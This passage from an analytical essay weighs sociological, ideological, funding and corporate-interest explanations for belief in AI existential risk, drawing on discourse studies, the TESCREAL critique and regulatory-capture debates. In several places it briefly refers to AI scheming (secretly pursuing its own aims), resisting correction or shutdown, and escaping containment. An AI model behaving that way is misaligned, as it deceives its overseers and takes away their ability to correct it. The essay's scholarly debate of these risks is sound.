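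### How the vision of AGI spread

The vision began with a small group around Goertzel, who published a book on AGI with his colleague Cassio Pennachin in 2007. Institutions then adopted it. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), OpenAI made the term respectable among companies, investors and journalists in 2018, when it announced its mission to ensure that AGI benefits "all of humanity". Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion more from SoftBank and other investors. President Trump has endorsed Stargate, a $500 billion project to build infrastructure for AI.

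Finally, people stop noticing that the vision rests on assumptions. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, which found that the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive.

Warnings spread in a similar way. The Center for AI Safety published its statement about extinction in 2023, and that September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) also mentions a California bill on catastrophic risks that the Center helped to draft and the state's governor vetoed.

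These steps overlap in practice. The four governments were calling AI inevitable before the largest investments in OpenAI. An accurate forecast could also spread this way. ChatGPT had been available for two months when Microsoft announced its partnership, so Microsoft's managers could judge a product as well as a promise. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from the Harvard program, describes how imagined futures help to justify investment in science and technology, and how advances then reaffirm those futures. Anyone who thinks the vision alone drove the investment has to separate its effect from that of the advances.

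### What close reading can show

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, examined two essays from the autumn of 2024. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote *The Intelligence Age*, which is about a thousand words long. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is about ten times longer. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, which means asking what an author's wording and omissions take for granted and whose authority they support. He found four moves in both essays:

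- *Self-exemption.* The author distances himself from prophecy and then prophesies. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets of salvation, and goes on to predict the end of most cancer and a doubled human lifespan.
- *Teleological naturalization.* The author presents AGI as the next stage of history. Altman puts an Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages.
- *Qualified acknowledgment.* The author admits that there are risks but doesn't let them change his conclusions.
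- *Implicit indispensability.* The author describes a future that nobody could reach without companies like his, while hardly mentioning his own. Amodei names Anthropic twice.

Anyone can check these findings against the essays. Barkett also thinks that the position of the two companies pushes whoever leads them towards this rhetoric, because two rivals with different attitudes to risk wrote in such similar ways. Two essays are weak evidence for that. He grants that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity, and he has no comparable company whose leader writes differently. He also did not study readers, so he can't say whether the essays persuaded anyone.

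Barkett says he is not arguing that Altman and Amodei are wrong, but some of his observations do bear on how far to trust them. Amodei guesses that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, and Barkett points out that this range does not come from any model, which is a good first-order reason not to rely on it. Barkett also objects, correctly, that Altman's three-word summary of decades of research, "deep learning worked", hides the investments and decisions behind the result, but this has no bearing on whether deep learning worked.

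Both essays are mainly about benefits. They support the first part of the AI risk belief, that AI will reach very high capability, and say much less about whether people could correct such an AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose texts that deal with danger more directly. They compared three manifestos, each representing one group:

| Group | Text | What the authors expect |
|---|---|---|
| Those who fear extinction | *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky cofounded | Catastrophe, unless governments jointly halt or strictly control development |
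| Accelerationists | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen | Abundance, provided that regulators stay out of the way |
| Critics of present harms | The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2022) | Deeper inequality, unless communities gain control of the technology |

For each text, they asked what future it describes, what social order and values it favours, what role it gives to science, and how much people can still change. They concluded that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy it proposes.

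This uses the word too loosely. A doctor who says that a patient will die without surgery is making a conditional prediction, which may be correct. MIRI's prediction has the same form. Close reading can show that MIRI considers few alternatives to its remedy, but it can't show whether good alternatives exist. Oldenburg and Papyshev also admit that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, and they suggest interviews to find out.

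Still, they follow the symmetry principle better than most writers on this subject. They find the same fault in people who dismiss the risk of extinction as in people who fear it, so the fault can't be a reason to side with either.

They propose that governments work mainly from observed harms and treat worst cases as hypotheses to test. They answer the objection that evidence of a catastrophe might arrive too late by citing nuclear regulation, which improved after accidents such as Three Mile Island. But they concede that a loss of control over AI might leave no second chance, and they don't try to settle whether the comparison holds. Their case depends heavily on whether it does, and a reader would have to study AI systems rather than manifestos to find out.

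### From "imagined" to "unfounded"

Belsunces Gonçalves is willing to call the vision wrong. He calls AGI a case of *deep hype*, by which he means overpromising about a future so distant and vague that nobody can check the promises now. Drawing on statements by AGI's promoters, he describes nine kinds of uncertainty that keep the hype going. Four are about what AGI is, what it would do, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five are about its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

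Following van Lente and two colleagues, he argues that vagueness helps promoters because a broad promise is easier to sustain after a disappointment than a narrow one. If a drug like insulin fails, its promoters have little to fall back on, whereas the promoters of AGI can turn to another application. AGI is indeed a vague term, and *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) found that definitions of it rest on incompatible values and assumptions. A forecast of AGI can't be checked unless the forecaster says what would count as AGI. This is less of a problem for predictions of a specific ability, such as out-planning the people who are trying to switch a system off.

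Belsunces Gonçalves also calls AGI a *sociotechnical fiction*, something that does not exist yet but that people with scientific authority present as fact. Up to this point he has claimed only that AGI is imagined. He now adds that it is a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", and cites several authors who argue that current methods cannot produce AGI. But he also cites two researchers who think that language models already are AGI, and he describes its feasibility as controversial. The controversy he describes is not enough to show that AGI is infeasible.

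He also says that predicted dates often shift with funding cycles and competition, but the forecasts he quotes don't show this. In 2011 Legg gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028. In 2024 Amodei said it could come as early as 2026, or much later, and in 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said 2030. These dates come from three different people and lie within four years of each other. To show that funding affects forecasts, he would have to follow one person's forecasts through several rounds of funding.

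He acknowledges that technical results strengthened the belief. In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that larger models performed better, and ChatGPT's success seemed to confirm it. In his view this "blurred the line between fiction and fact". The strengthened belief might also be a reasonable response to the evidence.

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, moves more quickly from treating speculation about advanced AI as imagined to treating it as unfounded. His critical overview does not draw on a systematic corpus. He traces the speculation to science fiction, religious longing and business interests, and concludes that it is "utterly frivolous but not harmless". He adds that most scholars of existential risk are white men from wealthy Western countries. That could be a reason to suspect that they share blind spots, but it does not identify any mistake.

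Grba also offers first-order reasons. Intelligence has no agreed definition, and superintelligence has no precedent from which to estimate the odds. The lack of a precedent counts equally against confident alarm and confident dismissal. He also sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. But the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't require this, because it holds that the software would seek power only as a means to its goal.

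### When an omission is a flaw

Bareis and colleagues had the largest and best-documented corpus. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for work on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. They found 233 records, of which 45 were duplicates. They kept 110 of the remaining 188 after reading the abstracts, and 81 after a fuller reading. At least two of the three authors read each of the 81.

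Bareis and colleagues report that many of the papers describe dangerous AI as conscious, sentient or autonomous, and tend to assume that machines will become so. They find that calculations of when a catastrophe will happen, or how probable it is, are very common, and that almost no paper discusses the material, economic and political conditions on which AI depends, such as chips, investment and the power of large companies. They use words like "many" and "almost no" rather than counts, so a reader can't tell how common each fault is.

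From this, Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures in these papers are "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. The historian David Brock used that phrase for problems that would be nice to have, compared with the ones people actually face. Bareis and colleagues had said earlier that such futures can be neither proved nor disproved. They now judge them implausible mainly because of what the papers leave out.

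They could correctly reply that this isn't an argument from social origin. A forecast that requires ever more computing power but ignores the supply of chips is badly supported, whoever made it and whatever the motive. In one of the 81 papers, for example, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that slowing hardware progress, declining research productivity and the laws of physics are obstacles to an AI rapidly improving itself. Readers can test that against data on growth rates without knowing anything about the people he criticises.

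But leaving out a factor makes a forecast too high only if including it would have lowered the forecast. Bareis and colleagues list geopolitical conflict over chips among the neglected conditions. A shortage of chips could delay powerful AI, while rivalry between states could make governments less willing to stop a dangerous project. The invented figures used earlier for the four parts of the AI risk belief were 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.10. Suppose the shortage lowers the first figure to 0.6 and the rivalry raises the third, the chance that people fail to correct the AI, to 0.7. The product is then 0.105, so although the forecaster was wrong to ignore chips, including them hardly changes her answer.

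Refuting a bad argument for a conclusion doesn't refute the better ones. A paper that takes machine consciousness for granted has a serious gap, but an AI could pursue a badly stated goal without being conscious. Bareis and colleagues' search also couldn't find every relevant argument, because it required phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" or "rogue AI". It would miss a laboratory study of whether AI systems resist correction if the study didn't contain any such phrase. The researchers acknowledge that the two databases don't cover all publications or views. But they mention only in passing the technical reasons for expecting AI systems to acquire unintended goals, which is also an omission by the standard they apply to others.

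### Technologies that arrived

Successful technologies have imaginaries too. South Korea, one of the two countries in Jasanoff and Kim's original study, now gets roughly 30% of its electricity from nuclear power. Belsunces Gonçalves names both "cloud computing" and the "metaverse" as metaphors through which sociotechnical fictions guide investment. Cloud computing became an ordinary business, while the metaverse, a shared virtual world, has so far disappointed its promoters. However, he likens AGI to nuclear fusion, quantum computing and brain-computer interfaces, which he describes as perpetually just beyond reach, a description that excludes any technology that has arrived.

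To measure how strongly an imaginary counts as evidence that a technology will arrive, we would have to compare how often technologies that arrived had one with how often technologies that failed did. If the figures were, hypothetically, 90% and 80%, the likelihood ratio would be 1.125, and someone who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving should raise it to about 11% on learning that AGI has an imaginary. None of the five studies provides real figures. The nearest thing to a track record is a statement by the Expectations Network, a group of researchers founded in 2002, that early hypes are often "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes". This is a reason to discount extravagant promises, but it doesn't give a rate or show that people exaggerate dangers as much as benefits.

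### The four questions applied to imaginaries

The causal account is well documented on who published what and who paid for it, but weak on why people believe, because none of the five studies asked any believers. Asking them might show that some came to fear AI through Altman's essays or MIRI's manifesto, and others through using the systems.

Whether the cause is truth-sensitive depends on which part of the belief we consider. Companies that promise very capable AI have to show investors and customers working products from time to time, and repeated failures would make the promise harder to sell. So the spread of the claim that AI will be very capable depends partly on the facts. The claim that an AI would resist correction could spread without such a check, as the story of Frankenstein's monster did. Experiments on AI systems could provide a check, but the five studies don't examine whether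 such experiments have influenced what people believe.

Barkett's analysis matters most to a reader who relies on testimony, such as one who expects AGI because the head of OpenAI does. It matters much less to someone who has worked through the steps that Swoboda and colleagues set out, though she could check those steps for gaps using Bareis and colleagues' list of neglected conditions.

The rival belief has imaginaries too. Andreessen's future of abundance is one candidate. Another is the expectation that AI will remain a tool that officials can manage, which is less conspicuous because it sounds like common sense. Oldenburg and Papyshev find this expectation in the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into risk classes in advance. Sorting them this way presupposes that regulators can foresee the risks. This expectation also started with particular people, and institutions have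 since written it into law.

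## Explanations from community, funding and ideology

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues opened a 2024 study of AI safety with an invented undergraduate whose path they consider realistic. She worries about technology, joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and starts following online forums about AI. She takes a job building language models, and in her spare time she reads papers from the same forums on how to make the models safer. The researchers wanted to know what creates and sustains the community she joined.

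Ahmed and her colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one *epistemic community*, whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. It includes effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists, who give great weight to how our actions affect the far future. According to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked, the researchers examined four sites: online community-building (including career advice), forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Such a study can show how a belief spreads, but not how many people would have held it anyway.

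### Four ways to pass on a belief

Recruitment can spread a false belief as well as a true one. *Now What*, a post on LessWrong, describes what it calls the movement's "pyramid scheme" argument, that a newcomer can multiply her impact by recruiting others like herself. If she believes in the danger, this argument appeals to her just as much when the danger is imaginary. But forums also let members criticise one another within hours. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Krueger used LessWrong in 2023 to list the reasons safety researchers gave him for not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues. One was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The more selective Alignment Forum is a weaker check, because new members must first win the trust of existing ones.

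A forecast can spread because it contains a striking number, which people repeat without its assumptions. A forecast with a date is also easy to refute. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* mentions that Yudkowsky once predicted that the Singularity, the point at which self-improving AI advances beyond human understanding, would come in 2025. It didn't. Predictions of what AI will be able to do can be corrected this way, but predictions of extinction can't, because nobody would be alive to confirm a correct one.

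Research papers can mislead when their authors hope for a particular result. Transformer quotes researchers who fear that studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, are repeating the mistakes of the people who tried to teach apes language 50 years ago. Most of these studies come from a small, overlapping group of authors who were already worried about AI and may read too much into what the systems do. Other laboratories can correct such errors by repeating the experiments. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, which are about making AI systems act as people intend. None cited an independent check of its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Navaie coded the papers alone and had no comparison sample from the rest of AI research, so the pilot doesn't show that safety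 researchers check each other's work less than other AI researchers do.

The organiser of a prize competition chooses the question, and a prize for solving a problem assumes that the problem exists. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ways to get an AI to report what it really believes instead of what people would approve of. According to EA Crux Project, a wiki, the center received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but nobody has won the main prizes of $50,000 and $100,000. The judges were at least willing to say that the problem remained unsolved. A prize for the best argument that AI is not dangerous would test the belief in AI risk itself.

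### Gebru and Torres's genealogy

Ahmed and colleagues describe how a community works today. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres instead trace the pursuit of AGI back to the nineteenth century. They named their subject TESCREAL, after seven ideologies:

| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become more than human |
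| Extropianism | An early, libertarian form of transhumanism that expects intelligence and order to grow without limit |
| Singularitarianism | Machines smarter than people will soon transform the world |
| Cosmism | Our descendants will merge with machines and remake the universe |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better (the community around LessWrong, not the older philosophy) |
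| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good |
| Longtermism | The far future matters enormously, because most people may live then |

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) draws on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money and organisations, and histories of eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley links eugenics to transhumanism, which he promoted in 1957, two years before he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Another link is the Extropian movement, in which Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part. Donors also connect the groups. Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million and was an early investor in DeepMind.

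In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in eugenics, that eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread in the movement, and that its members use the language of safety to evade accountability. They recommend building systems with a well-defined purpose instead of pursuing AGI.

These conclusions are mostly about values and conduct. Huxley's eugenics might help explain why somebody wants to replace humanity with something more intelligent, but it has no bearing on whether an AI would resist being switched off. Gebru and Torres also give a first-order argument that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do everything, because they can't say which tasks to test it on. Someone who fears losing control of AI could use the same argument.

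The genealogy also explains less about the AI risk belief than it seems to. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres places both Yudkowsky and Andreessen in the bundle, though Yudkowsky expects AGI to kill everyone and Andreessen thinks the chance of that is very low. An ideology they share can't explain why they disagree, so it drops out of the story, as Bloor said the electron did. At most it might explain why both men expect AI to be extremely powerful.

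Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders may miss, but objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all. An effective altruist can fear AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, since anyone who expected AI to kill everyone within 30 years would worry about it, longtermist or not. Torres, for example, rejects the bundle but, Brennan reports, supports a moratorium on AI research and has written that a global catastrophe is almost certain at the current rate of technological development.

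Brennan also mentions that Torres used to be a longtermist and calls the subject a personal issue for them. This is a small argument from social origin, and it could count against Torres or in their favor, because a former member may have both a grudge and inside knowledge.

### The comparison with religion

Torres calls the bundle a secular religion that promises a heaven people build themselves and resurrection for those who have their bodies frozen, with AGI as either its god or its demon. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, matches the AI story to six stages of apocalyptic stories: a corrupt world (our flawed bodies and minds), a prophecy (superintelligence is coming), a time of troubles (people lose their jobs), a threat to humanity's survival (a badly designed AI), a rescue (researchers find out how to control it) and a utopia (an age of abundance). He also mentions a Wikipedia list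 of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. He infers from the similarities that policymakers should give warnings about AI less weight, and that the warnings are mainly interesting for the old, repressed fears behind them.

If the list of past doomsday predictions is meant as an argument about probability, the argument is that AI warnings belong to a class of predictions that have always failed. The list shows that people often predict the end of the world on bad grounds, which is a reason to start out skeptical. But the perfect record of failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would have been left to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

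A better test would use disasters that leave witnesses, such as epidemics, famines and dam failures. A researcher could collect old warnings of such disasters, have someone who doesn't know the outcomes score each one for Thelot's six steps, and compare the accurate warnings with the false alarms. The resemblance counts against a warning only if it is more common among the false alarms. If 60% of false alarms and 40% of accurate warnings fitted the pattern, someone who had given AI a 10% chance of causing extinction should lower it to about 7%. No such figures exist, and some of the steps can hardly distinguish true warnings from false ones. Thelot's example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. An astronomer who correctly warned of an asteroid would also predict a disaster, say that humanity's survival was at stake and call for a rescue.

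An accurate warning doesn't need the corrupt world or the utopia, so these elements might be more revealing. But they belong more to the promise of AGI than to the belief in AI risk. A person can fear that nobody will be able to switch an AI off without believing that an AI people could switch off would bring paradise.

Thelot's conclusion about policy would not follow even if the comparison lowered the probability a good deal. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, states a rule familiar from aviation: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. A government that believed there was a 7% chance of human extinction, or even 1%, could not treat the risk as a curiosity. The rule needs a lower limit on probability, because otherwise anyone could demand attention by predicting something terrible enough. Brennan says longtermist philosophers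 themselves regard arguments from minuscule probabilities as paradoxes to solve.

In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell (2025) prefers a comparison with Renaissance alchemists, who also sought endless wealth and eternal life with the support of credulous rulers. He concedes that the visions of AI's promoters are "not inherently stupid" and may have made the first breakthroughs possible. Alchemy is poor support for the view that an old dream must be an idle one, because although the alchemists never found their elixir, physicists have since turned other metals into gold, if only in minute quantities.

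### A small world with few donors

Farrell calls the people who dominate debates about AI a "monocultural community". Transformer, a publication that takes the danger seriously, makes a similar criticism in more detail. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also a leading donor to AI safety and has close ties to effective altruism. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* estimates that philanthropists gave AI safety $110–130 million in 2024, and that about 1,100 people worked in the field full time in 2025. The two sums cover different periods and perhaps different activities, but they suggest that a single donor supplies a large share of the money.

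Transformer also describes researchers in London and around San Francisco who work, live and fall in love within the same circle, and warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. Its example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks compute their answers. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks the field's enthusiasm for this research is misguided and attributes that enthusiasm to Anthropic's leaders and to grantmakers. If he is right, donors influence which research people do, but it would take separate evidence to show that they also influence how dangerous people think AI is.

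Hiring could have that effect. After three people left one forecasting organisation for a startup, the forum user casebash complained in *casebash's Shortform* that people less worried about AI had used what they learned there to profit from the boom. He wrote that such organisations need a range of views to counter bias, but should now be more careful about whom they hire. If an organisation responded by hiring only people worried about AI, its reports would express more worry without anyone on its staff changing their mind or being insincere.

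One event roughly tested whether the belief depends on money. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was financing a large new fund for effective altruist and longtermist causes. His company went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved, but concern about AI spread faster than ever in the following year, so the belief did not depend on that particular donor. However, other donors remained, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, so the bankruptcy can't show what would have happened with no money at all.

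### Producing believers or attracting them

Before anyone had spoken at the Harvard event described earlier, the attendees' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 50.5%. The organisers had attracted people who were already worried, and may not have needed to persuade them. However, according to Transformer, many prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with helping them decide to join the field. Both accounts can be true, since a forum may attract people who are slightly worried and make them very worried.

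The belief doesn't require the present community, since writers expressed it decades before LessWrong. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that as machines became more capable, "the catastrophe" of their dominance came nearer (quoted in Wang 2024, *Contesting AI Safety*). Good published his argument about self-improving machines five years later. But these are not three independent sources. Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the war, and Turing referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose characters had already destroyed their machines for fear of being supplanted. These early statements also don't explain why a programmer believes the same thing today.

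The late converts are more informative. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped invent modern neural networks and had long careers outside the AI safety community. In 2023 both said that recent progress had made them much more worried. Hinton had thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. The theory that people believe in AI risk only because they joined a subculture as students doesn't explain these two men's beliefs. They had known about the arguments for years without being alarmed and became worried after the systems improved, as we would expect if their belief depended partly on evidence. But public alarm grew at the same time, and the two men are friends who may have influenced each other. They are also famous partly because they changed their minds. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them and saw the same progress, continued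 to dismiss the danger.

To tell whether a community produces beliefs about AI risk or attracts people who already hold them, researchers need a comparison group. Applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, have risen roughly twentyfold over three years, according to Transformer, and it is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. It must turn away many applicants who are nearly as good as those it admits. Suppose a survey before the admissions decision found that both the admitted and the narrowly rejected applicants put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, while students in the same departments who never applied put it at 5%. A year later, the admitted students say 30% and the narrowly rejected ones say 22%. The programme would then have added about 8 percentage points. It could not have caused the original 15-point gap between applicants and non-applicants, though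 the forums might have.

Even this result would leave open whether the programme had informed its students or indoctrinated them. Giving both groups the planted-error test described earlier, with arguments for and against the danger, could help to show which. The admitted students' extra worry would deserve some respect if they had become better at finding errors on both sides, but not if they had improved only at finding errors in reassuring arguments.

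### What the community's agreement is worth

Critics can argue that few people choose a career in AI safety unless they already think AI is dangerous, so a poll of the field would find widespread worry whether or not the danger was real. This argument doesn't require showing that the community brainwashes anyone. Shared donors and forums then make members' opinions still more alike, so the number of people who hold them makes the evidence look stronger than it is, as may be the case with the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*.

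This is a strong argument against treating the number of believers within AI safety as evidence. It gives no reason to think AI is safe, and it applies less to people outside the field. The median estimate of 5% in the 2023 survey came from 1,321 AI researchers. EA Crux Project counts only 600 full-time technical safety workers two years later, so most of those respondents presumably worked on something else. Some may have picked up their opinions from the forums, but they did not choose their jobs because of those opinions.

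Believers can also reply that their arguments are public, so nobody has to trust the people who make them. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, for example, consider the objection that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to exterminate people, just as a state can seek power without destroying every rival. They are sympathetic to the objection and say that the force of arguments from instrumental convergence is still under investigation. They could reach that judgement without knowing who had funded whom. But the dispute is unsettled, and a reader who can't follow it still has to decide whom to trust.

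Such a reader should ask about the other side's community too. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded people who worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared their suspicion to that felt towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". University departments also select their members, share conferences and depend on a few funders. A student who feared AI in 2015 might have chosen another subject or kept quiet, which would have made her professors' lack of concern look more unanimous than it was. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left parallel communities mostly aside, but someone could study a computer science department of that period in the same way, by asking which students the professors took on, which papers the reviewers turned down and which ideas people laughed at.

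## Explanations from interest, applied to warnings and to dismissals

A computer science department that laughed at AI risk in 2015 had no product to protect. AI companies do have products, yet their leaders have said that AI might kill everyone, and many critics conclude that the warnings must pay. Critics on the left made this idea popular, and by late 2024 the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance were repeating versions of it, as the journalist Garrison Lovely notes in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*

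Warnings could benefit AI companies in at least four ways. They could make a product look powerful, attract investors and staff, help a company shape rules that disadvantage its rivals, or divert attention from the harm AI does now. Each of these interests would lead us to expect different behaviour from the companies.

### Making the product look powerful

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argues that warnings about existential risk make flawed systems look all-powerful. In its view, the warnings encourage people to use AI, feed the idea of an arms race with China, and mainly benefit the few companies that already control the data and computing power.

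This argument is about the effects of the warnings. The institute writes that they "coincidentally" often have the same effect as promises of AGI, but it doesn't say that companies warn in order to sell. Umbrella makers profit from forecasts of rain but don't cause the forecasts. To explain the warnings by their benefits, a critic would have to show that the companies expected those benefits and issued the warnings for that reason.

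Lovely reasons that if fear of AI helps sell it, the companies that gain most from AI should be spreading that fear. In late 2024 nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, but Elon Musk was the only current head of a big technology company who said explicitly that AI could cause extinction. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, said he had never worried about the technology.

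This is good evidence against the general claim that fear sells AI. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which were smaller and had more need to stand out. But a company can also advertise its power without frightening customers, by promising to cure cancer, as Amodei did. Fear may even be bad for business. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, quotes a campaign finance researcher who thinks the companies underestimated how much the public despises new data centres and systems that might take people's jobs and "maybe kill us all".

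### Attracting investors and staff

If companies warn to raise money and recruit idealistic engineers, they should warn most while they are small. Sam Altman's record up to 2024 fits this. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By November 2023, when OpenAI was rich and famous, he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. A year later, in *The Intelligence Age*, the only drawback he specified was disruption to the labour market. Lovely thinks that investors, lawyers and the fear of regulation pushed him towards optimism, though he allows that Altman may have honestly changed his mind.

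In 2026 the companies began warning again. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development, even if it meant less growth. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were no longer small. Each was worth close to $1 trillion in September, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

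A critic could reply that a frightening technology looks valuable to people about to buy shares. But if the need to please investors explains the calm of 2024, the critic has to explain why the same need produced alarm in 2026. An explanation that fits both is of little use unless the critic can use it to predict which will occur.

Some people also warned about AI before they had anything to gain. Turing, Wiener and Good were not selling AI. Altman's 2015 post appeared nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding, although he may already have been planning the company. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may found a company in the hope of building it more safely, in which case the belief led to the financial interest. That interest may still make it harder for the founder to change their mind.

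Others doubt that the executives mean what they say. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that Altman, Amodei and Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at about 10–25%, yet continue to develop AI at full speed. This looks odd, but an executive who expects his rivals to carry on may think that stopping alone would achieve nothing. That reasoning is convenient for him, but he may sincerely believe it. An employee of one of these companies, who had discussed the founders' worry in private with "basically everyone relevant", told Lovely that it was usually genuine. One anonymous employee's account is weak evidence, though it matches Lovely's own experience of reporting on the industry.

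### Shaping the rules

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry gets the government to regulate in the industry's interest. If AI companies warn about risks to achieve this, we would expect them to support rules that mainly burden their competitors and resist rules that bind their own companies. A reader replying to Lovely's essay cited, as a possible example, OpenAI's argument that companies should not openly release models above a certain level of capability. Such a rule would protect OpenAI from competitors who give their models away.

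The companies' positions on actual bills are mixed:

- **California's SB 1047 (2024).** Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed this bill, which Lovely calls the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States.
- **The federal FRONTIER Act (July 2026).** The bill would require independent audits and incident reports, with requirements that depend on a developer's size. Its sponsors say it focuses on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September OpenAI endorsed the audits, the first time it had supported such a federal requirement, as told in CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.
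- **A Massachusetts proposal.** Large developers would have to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The companies disagree about it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

Opposing SB 1047 fits the capture theory, but it also fits an ordinary dislike of regulation. Meta, for example, opposed the bill without having warned of extinction. OpenAI's support for the audits fits the capture theory less well, because the costs would fall mainly on companies like OpenAI.

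The best evidence for capture is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that *Politico* published in October 2026. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act. Both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let the evaluators certify themselves. To block a dangerous model, the government would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider the harm of blocking the model but not the harm of releasing it. Both bills would override state laws on the most advanced AI, but Anthropic's would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on security and on AI systems that escape containment, but concludes that the company's business interests outweighed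 its concern for safety.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law, and he promised to revise the wording about state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) includes his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and rejects the defence.

Anthropic warned loudly and then proposed a mild law, as the capture theory predicts. But the draft is better evidence of what Anthropic wants from Congress than of why people at the company fear AI. They could fear both AI and a government that might use strong powers against their company. The angriest critics of the draft were AI safety advocates, so their belief in AI risk was evidently not just a tool of Anthropic's lobbying.

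### Diverting attention from present harms

Swoboda and colleagues also reconstruct what they call the *distraction argument*. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects. The second is that, if so, such talk distracts from the harm AI causes today. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would cause distraction.

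| Alleged effect | What they found |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Executives dominate the debate and call for self-regulation | Executives are prominent, but they are in other industries too, where they usually play risks down |
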